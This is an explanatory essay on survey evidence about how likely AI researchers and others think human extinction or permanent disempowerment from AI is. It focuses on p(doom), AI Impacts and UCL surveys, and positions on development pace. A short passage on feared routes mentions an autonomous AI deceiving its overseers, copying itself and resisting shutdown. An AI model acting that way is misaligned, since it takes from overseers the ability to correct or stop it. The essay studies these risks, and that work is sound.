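# How seriously AI researchers, tech leaders, effective altruists and accelerationists take the risk of human extinction from AI

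## What does extinction-level risk mean, and who disagrees about it?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently unable to direct their own future. People who build and study AI disagree widely about how likely this is. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A second dispute is over how fast companies should build more capable systems.

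Both disputes reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, many of them from people who didn't know that AI researchers made such estimates.

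### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes it from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. People could survive, and even prosper, under permanent disempowerment.

Existential catastrophe is the wider term that covers both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) listed human extinction as only one of four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological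 maturity, reaches it in a bad form that can't be fixed, or reaches it in a good form and then ruins its prospects.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives cases of existential catastrophe that a definition limited to extinction would miss, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently. She also points out that the concept depends on a value judgement. If other intelligent and sentient beings, such as AI systems, replaced *Homo sapiens*, an impartial observer need not call that a catastrophe. Two people can therefore expect the same future and disagree about whether it counts as doom.

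Discussions of extinction risk often include lesser disasters. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a far lower threshold, giving over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. For that study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. A million deaths is roughly one person in eight thousand, so the result is very weak evidence about extinction.

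Everyday usage is looser still. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Scribner notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control to others. Surveys often combine several outcomes in one question. The best-known question put to AI researchers covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticises a similar phrase, asking which outcomes are similarly bad to extinction. Philosophers have answers, but survey respondents have to supply their own on the spot, and the results don't show which they chose.

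To see how much this matters, take an imaginary researcher with the following beliefs about what AI will do.

| Outcome | Within ten years | By 2100 | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| People survive but lose control for good | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Either one | 5% | 18% | 30% |

She puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 2%, of disempowerment by 2100 at 12%, and of either one at any time at 30%. A newspaper could honestly report her as a sceptic or as a pessimist, depending on which estimate it quoted.

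Deadlines and conditions also change when people repeat a claim. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted him correctly but then restated the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported Hubinger's view that current risks are low and described the future danger as one "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in his widely quoted sentence.

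Risk estimates can depend heavily on the conditions attached to them. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for a risk of about 50% with no stated time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI for a reported 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepts the 70% for that case, puts the risk at 10% otherwise, and thinks the two cases equally likely would have an overall estimate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. Quoting only the 70% would leave out how they expect governments and companies to respond.

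### What kind of number a p(doom) is

People in the field call these figures p(doom), meaning a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A p(doom) is a degree of belief because there are no past cases to count. An insurer can divide plane crashes by flights, but there is no record of past civilisations that built superhuman AI. Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. He gives the example of a cave where a hungry lion might live. If you cannot tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters to your decision, even if it happens to be empty.

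Many people think p(doom) estimates should be dropped. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and cites the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models to draw on here. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, put the risk at 10% to 20% in August 2026, but Scribner reports that he also said anyone who offers such estimates is making a wild guess.

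Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that forecasts of extinction are hard to test. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock made predictions testable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, then checking the result. But if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check whether the forecast was right. Forecasting smaller disasters partly avoids this problem, because people can observe and learn from them. Tetlock is part of a project in which AI forecasters do this for losses ranging from a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

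These objections are good reasons not to treat a p(doom) as a measurement, but they don't favor low numbers over high ones. A confident zero is also a guess, and, as Bostrom replied, a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify. A p(doom) is better evidence of roughly how worried someone is than of the actual risk. Even as a gauge of worry it is imprecise, because inside an AI company, as Axios observes, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

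The mean and median of such estimates can differ widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the question about extinction or disempowerment. It reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. Ten invented answers show how the two can differ: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 15.6%. Without the two highest answers, the mean falls to 4.5% but the median only to 4%. So "the average researcher says 16%" and "the typical researcher says 5%" can describe the same people, and the gap mostly reflects a very worried minority.

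Survey results also depend on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI extinction risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference from the researchers' answers to self-selection, meaning that people who choose to attend such an event differ from those who don't. Changed wording and the years between the surveys probably contributed too.

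### The routes people fear

Most accounts of how AI could cause an extinction-level catastrophe describe one or more of four routes. First, people could misuse AI to design biological weapons or cripple essential infrastructure. Second, people could lose control of an autonomous system whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended, if it deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists being shut down. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. The third route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI in turn, until humans can no longer oversee the most capable models, known as frontier AI. Fourth, people could slowly lose influence over the main systems of society. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from January 2025, argues that ordinary incentives could cause this without a sudden leap in capability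 or a hostile machine.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a future AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means one far more capable than any human at nearly everything.

Some of the routes are easier to observe today than others. The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion", and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, report that engineers now use parts of the self-improvement loop. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, a human still audits the results, although AI companies publish only part of what they do. The slow route, gradual disempowerment, has a different weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of it assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose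 control. That assumption may not hold, because AI development itself depends on working institutions.

The risk of extinction is also harder to establish than the risk of disaster. Humans live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that AI can cause grave harm supports the early steps of such a case but doesn't settle the later ones. A case for disempowerment doesn't have to explain why all three would fail, which is one reason a person may think disempowerment much more likely than extinction.

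### Four groups that overlap

AI researchers study and build AI systems in universities and companies. The field got its name in the 1950s. AI safety grew up as a specialty within it, and most researchers work on other things. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write an influential early safety paper in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

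The tech leaders are founders, chief executives and investors, such as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. They have worried about AI for years. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to make AGI benefit humanity, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as their stated purpose.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers at Oxford, and much of its early effort went to global poverty. Part of the movement came to prioritize existential risk under the influence of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, calculated that if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup>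 future lives are at stake. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Someone who accepts this reasoning can put existential risk first even if their p(doom) is low.

Accelerationists want AI developed faster, or at least without deliberate slowing. Some care most about growth and medicine, others about national rivalry or freedom from regulation. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose central principle is faster development, began online in 2022 and took its name in response to effective altruism.

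Most of the prominent figures belong to more than one group. Amodei is both a researcher and a company head. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the main institutions of EA giving, went to work at Anthropic in 2025. Some people have also moved towards acceleration. The founders of Mechanize, a company that set out in 2025 to automate all work, came from Epoch AI, a research group with EA funding. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* described the factions as fluid in 2023, and McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) also rejects the picture of two opposing sides. Group averages can mislead because the same person may be counted in two or three groups.

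### Positions on pace

What someone believes about the risk is one thing, and what they want done about speed is another. Positions on speed run roughly from fast to slow:

- *Accelerate*: remove obstacles and build faster.
- *Continue*: develop at the rate that competition sets, with safety work alongside.
- *Pacing*: hold development to a deliberately slower rate, for instance through an international treaty.
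- *Pause*: stop for a time. An open letter of March 2023 asked for six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Musk signed, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted.
- *Ban*: prohibit some kind of AI outright. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and some of the campaigners whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered want all work on it to halt immediately.

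The people most afraid of AI are sometimes, but not always, the ones who most want to slow it down. Coxon and Hubinger shared a fear and an employer, but Coxon resigned while Hubinger spoke as the head of a team there. The Internet Governance Project (2026) sees a similar tension in policy, where many of the big players want to believe both in slowing down to keep control of AI and in racing to beat China.

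How much of the dispute over speed comes from different estimates of the risk? If these explained most of it, people with the same p(doom) would mostly want the same pace, and someone whose p(doom) rose would move towards pacing, a pause or a ban. Otherwise, there would have to be other reasons. People may weigh present lives against future ones differently, doubt that delay makes anyone safer, expect a rival to carry on regardless, or stand to gain from speed.

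## What probability of extinction do AI researchers give?

When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013, the respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that advanced machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Most of the later evidence comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It released the newest round's results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 researchers took part. All had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

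If more than half of a group answer 10% or more, the group's median is at least 10%, which is double the 5% usually quoted from the 2023 round. But the two figures may not be comparable, because AI Impacts words its extinction question in more than one way. On one wording, 51% of the 2023 respondents had already answered 10% or more. If "over half" refers to that wording, researchers' estimates may have changed little in a year.

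The 2024 answers are also about two years old. Alexander expects that current numbers would be higher. This is plausible because AI has advanced a great deal since then, but an earlier period of progress did not raise researchers' estimates. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and researchers brought forward their forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, yet their average estimate of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but this result does not show what probability of extinction they would give.

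### Four questions about the worst outcome

The 2023 round shows how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked about the worst outcome in four ways, and nearly every respondent answered two of the questions.

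Everyone received a question about the overall impact of AI. They were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

At the end of the survey, each respondent also received a more direct question, picked at random from three versions. In the general version, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The loss-of-control version was the same, except that the cause had to be "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version was the general question limited to the next 100 years.

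| Question (2023 round) | People who answered | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Limiting the question to the next century left the median at 5% but lowered the share of researchers who gave 10% or more from 47% to 41%. Researchers were randomly assigned to one version of the question, which makes the two groups comparable, so it seems that most of those who see a risk of 10% or more would still put it that high within a century.

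The gap between the means is larger, with 16.2% for the general version and 9% for the overall-impact question. One might expect the overall-impact question to have the higher mean. It assumes that machines will outperform humans at everything, which should raise an estimate of disaster if it changes it at all, and "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment. A difference in who answered is an unlikely explanation, because the people who answered the general version were a random subset of those who answered the overall-impact question.

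A better explanation is that the overall-impact question made people divide 100% among five outcomes. Someone who would say 30% when asked only about extinction may have just 15% left after assigning probabilities to the good, middling and mildly bad futures. It isn't obvious which answer better reflects what she believes. Considering all the alternatives is usually good practice in forecasting, but a list of five outcomes also encourages people to give each one some probability.

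### Why loss of control got the higher median

The median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version of the question and 5% for the general version. No one could consistently hold both views, because extinction from an inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general.

Nobody answered both versions, so no individual researcher made this mistake. Two random groups from the same population will differ slightly by chance, and rounding can make a slight difference look large. People asked for a probability tend to choose numbers such as 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50%, and few choose 7 or 8%. As opinion shifts upward, the median therefore stays at 5% until half the group has reached 10%, and then jumps to 10%.

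AI Impacts found that 47% of people who answered the general version gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% for the loss-of-control version. If everyone chose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median would be 5% for the general version and 10% for the other, so a difference of four people in a hundred would double it. With groups as large as the real ones, a gap of at least four percentage points would occur about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference.

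Luck may not be the whole explanation, though, because AI Impacts got the same two medians in 2022, from groups of only 149 and 162 people. A mild wording effect would account for both years. Loss of control is a specific scenario that people can picture, and psychologists have long known that a specific story can seem more likely than the general event that includes it. The two medians can't show that researchers consider loss of control more dangerous than AI as a whole.

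### How much of the estimate is about extinction

All four questions allow for outcomes in which people survive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says she chose the broad wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive. But nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% is for literal extinction. Grace thinks there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in about other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

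A much smaller study, a 2022 forecasting tournament cited by Grace and colleagues, did ask about extinction alone. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so the result doesn't establish that the figure for extinction alone is lower than the one for extinction and disempowerment together. Still, reporting the AI Impacts result as "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" goes beyond what the respondents said.

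A researcher can also put the risk at 5% and still be optimistic about AI. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Estimates of disaster varied little with seniority.

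AI Impacts asked 671 of the same researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can hold this view and still see a real chance of catastrophe. The most widely shared worry was the spread of false information with the help of AI, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

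### What changed between rounds

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023.

Measures that are more sensitive to the worried minority did fall. The mean dropped, as did the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The 2022 survey had only 738 respondents, from two conferences, and AI Impacts then expanded its invitations to six venues. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the expansion probably doesn't explain the drop.

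The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and, according to Alexander, 72% in 2024. The largest increase came between 2016 and 2022, when the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Researchers may have come to see safety work as more tractable or more respectable, or the same 5% may have felt more pressing once capable systems existed. Although most respondents in 2023 supported this higher priority, they disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better.

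### Objections to the questions

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the framing of the 2023 survey questions promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, objected in the same article that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction.

The framing objection has some merit. A researcher who has never considered the matter must produce a number on the spot, and being asked the question can make 0% feel overconfident. AI Impacts replies that it varies its wordings to detect such effects and reports the variation. The survey also covered many other topics, and half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the word "extinction" appeared, even as an example. The share of respondents who answered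 10% or above was also lowest on the overall-impact question, the only one of the four in which they were told to assume that machines will surpass humans.

AI Impacts can reply that the loss-of-control version of its question names a mechanism and got slightly higher answers, but this only partly meets van Erven's complaint. "Inability to control" is a broad category, and respondents still had to imagine for themselves how it would lead to everyone's death or permanent disempowerment, and why nobody would stop it. Few had done so at length. Only about one in ten said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what researchers suspect, though only weak evidence that they have worked through an argument for it.

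The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the tournament contains a more troubling result about wording. One group of respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Perhaps people say 5% when they mean "very unlikely", because a request for a percentage makes them think of whole numbers between 0 and 100.

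AI Impacts doubts this for several reasons. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% is hard to explain. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can't all be clumsy attempts to write a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't, although more thought would probably have corrected a simple mistake. The lightning result is, as far as Grace knows, a single observation.

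These replies are good evidence against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and wrote it down badly. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that many people have no settled number in mind and that the format of the question helps create one. Other answers in the survey show signs of this. Respondents in 2023 gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. If wording can shift a forecast by that much, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction is not worth much argument.

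### Money and affiliation

Another objection is that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has funding links to effective altruism and might shape its questions, or its choice of topic, to suit its backers. Scientific American reported critics' complaint that effective altruism's concern with existential risk distracts from harms that AI already causes.

Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money she raised for the survey went to respondents, who got about $50 each. Someone who wanted a biased answer would be unlikely to spend around $100,000 on reducing bias.

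Grace also has some evidence on whether the affiliations shown on the invitation affect the response rate. In 2022 she sent invitations under different combinations of affiliations, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an organisation well known for its warnings about AI) and none at all. The combinations of logos all drew response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace doesn't present this as a careful experiment, since she was also varying other parts of the invitation.

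This is a reasonable defence against the charge of rigging. It doesn't answer the milder charge about the choice of topic, because a team with other interests might have asked the same respondents about discrimination, privacy or labour rights instead. But that omission gives no reason to think the answers on extinction are wrong.

### The researchers who didn't answer

In 2023 AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take a survey, and 15% of them took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond than others, the survey would overstate how worried the field is.

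A response rate of 15% isn't unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, with about 10% to be expected when the mailing list is as long as this one. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 managed 4%. But a rate can be normal and still leave room for bias, so the checks that AI Impacts made matter more:

- *The invitation*. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction first came up on the third page.
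- *Dropping out*. Some 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Suppose that the missing 5% were the least worried people of all, and that another 5%, again the least worried, skipped the later extinction question. The medians would still be 5%.
- *Who took part*. Women answered at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their absence pulls the result down.
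- *Prior interest*. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was 5%, the same as for everyone.

The last of these is the most persuasive, because someone who can barely remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines is unlikely to have filled in a 15-minute survey to raise the alarm about them.

None of the checks can show what the 85% who didn't respond believe. In an EA Forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how much they could change the result, using the example of a reported 40% that should really be 20%. If 20% of all researchers held a view but 40% of respondents did, people with that view must have been about 2.7 times as likely to respond as people without it. With an overall response rate of 15%, that means 30% of the first group responded and 11% of the second. Such a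 large difference seems unlikely given the vague invitation and the cash payment.

The 5% median is more fragile than this example suggests. On the overall-impact question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If those people were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be half, and any larger difference would take the median below 5%. There are a few hints that some people may have stayed away because of their opinions. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined to take part why they did so. Only twelve answered, but two of them said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

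In 2019, a different team surveyed people who had published at the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. The team asked about a similar list of outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 20% responded, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In another survey, from 2022, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of that survey's target population took part.

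The typical AI researcher's estimate in 2023 was probably in the low to middle single digits, though the exact figure depends on how the question was worded and who replied. There is much stronger evidence that the worry is not a fringe view. Across the three direct questions, a total of roughly 1,200 published researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. They would still be a substantial group even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero. Grace says one reason for doing the survey was that people had often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried.

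### The same question, put to other groups

The self-selected audience at the Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the talks began, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists some differences in the question. The organisers added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to picture AI development without new safeguards, and they offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in. The ranges can't explain much of the gap, because counting everyone in the 40–60% band as 50% changes each answer by at most ten points. The added word could have mattered more, but it would be surprising if it alone raised the median from 5% to around 50%.

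Kauk put the general version of the question to 241 large language models in November 2026 and got a median answer of 10%. Their answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

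## What worries AI researchers most when no answer is suggested?

A survey that asks for the probability of extinction makes people think about extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked thousands of AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

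This doesn't necessarily contradict AI Impacts' surveys, in which the median researcher gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5% chance. A person can give an outcome a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

### Who answered and what they wrote

The UCL team collected 43,325 AI papers that had appeared between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team chose 99,516 of them at random, emailed them in June and July 2024, and offered no payment. It analysed 4,260 completed responses, or about 4% of the people it had invited. (The response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues report is 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.)

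About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. They came from a wider range of fields than AI Impacts' respondents, who had published at leading AI venues. The UCL list included scientists who use AI as a tool in other disciplines and social scientists who study its effects. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection, though it's hard to say which way it would skew the results.

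The open question drew 3,718 answers. Topic-sorting software did not help, so the team labelled the answers by hand, giving each one up to three of about 50 labels.

| Label | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
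| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

These are some of the most common labels, plus all those close to the subject of extinction. No single worry dominated. The shares for all the labels add up to about 137%, so many people named more than one thing even though the question asked for one. The 3.4% is the share who mentioned existential risk at all, including some who also mentioned something else.

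The same researchers were mostly positive about AI. When the UCL team asked about the overall balance, 87% said the benefits outweigh the risks or roughly equal them. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw the two as about equal, and 9% saw more risks. It would also be equally accurate to say that 42% thought the risks were at least as large as the benefits.

Someone who sees a favourable balance may still think the risks are large. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how much risk and how much benefit they saw. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of the scientists were ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the 20.6% who were simply positive. The scientists answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and rated social risks such as job losses and threats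 to personal liberty, so the result helps interpret the 87% but isn't evidence about extinction.

### How many were worried about losing control

The 3.4% depends on how the UCL team labeled the answers. The team put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk. It put an answer about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions, without knowing whether it shares our interests, under alignment and control. It gave a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" a separate label, although AI Impacts counts permanent disempowerment together with extinction.

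Karanam, who did most of the labelling, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

It is unclear how much larger the whole group was. The five labels closest to the subject (existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment) add up to 12%. Since one answer could carry up to three labels, between 4% and 12% of people must have written about at least one of these topics.

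The true figure is probably towards the top of that range. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine four other labels about how people use AI: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The percentages for those four add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers carried at least one of them, so few answers carried more than one. If the five labels about advanced AI and its control overlapped to a similar degree, they would cover roughly 11% of answers, slightly more than malicious use, the most common single label.

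That count is generous, however. One answer under "advanced AI" only called AGI the most interesting worry, and someone can worry about alignment without expecting catastrophe. I would not put much weight on 11% as a measure of fear of extinction, but 3.4% is too low as a measure of concern about losing control of AI.

The misuse labels are similarly ambiguous. Misuse is one way people fear AI could cause extinction, but some respondents clearly meant something else. One dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. Karanam notes that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case. An answer such as "it can be misused in the wrong hands" could refer to fake invoices or an engineered pandemic.

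### Probability and priority

A researcher could give human extinction a 5% chance in the long run and be almost certain that AI is already spreading false information. If she names the harm she thinks most likely, or the one she sees every day, she will say misinformation. She could therefore answer 5% to AI Impacts and misinformation to UCL without contradicting herself.

She would answer differently if she ranked dangers by expected deaths. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and even a 0.5% chance is 40 million. It is hard to see how misinformation could kill that many. The two surveys are therefore consistent, but together they suggest that few researchers choose their main worry by multiplying probability by harm. Some may care more about people alive now than about a distant event, or worry about things they feel able to change. Others may have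 written 5% because they were asked for a number, without believing it firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about. We can't tell from either survey which researchers fall into which group.

There is some evidence that the same people give both kinds of answer. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the same group of respondents gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment and most often chose misinformation as a serious concern. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, provides similar evidence from 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, surveyed between August and October 2024. Of these experts, 20% thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, and another 30% thought it somewhat likely. Yet only 15% felt more concerned than excited about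 the growing use of AI in daily life. Even if all of that 15% belonged to the half who thought major harm at least somewhat likely, about 35% of the experts thought so without being more concerned than excited. "Major harm" could mean far less than extinction.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to a direct test, because in late 2025 its expert panel members both rated the severity of AI risks and picked their three main concerns from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 8th as a concern but only 20th by severity. Part of this gap may arise because members rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose their concerns from the whole list. Other risks ranked high on both measures, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, which were the most common concern, chosen by 26.8%, and among those rated most severe.

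An open question about people's biggest worry can be a poor substitute for asking how likely they think extinction is. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, everyone might give extinction from AI a 5% chance but worry most about misinformation. In a second field of the same size, three people might be certain that AI will kill everyone while the other 97 think it impossible. On UCL's question, nobody in the first field and 3% of the second would name extinction. On AI Impacts' question, the median answer would be 5% in the first field and 0% in the second, so the two surveys would rank the fields in opposite orders.

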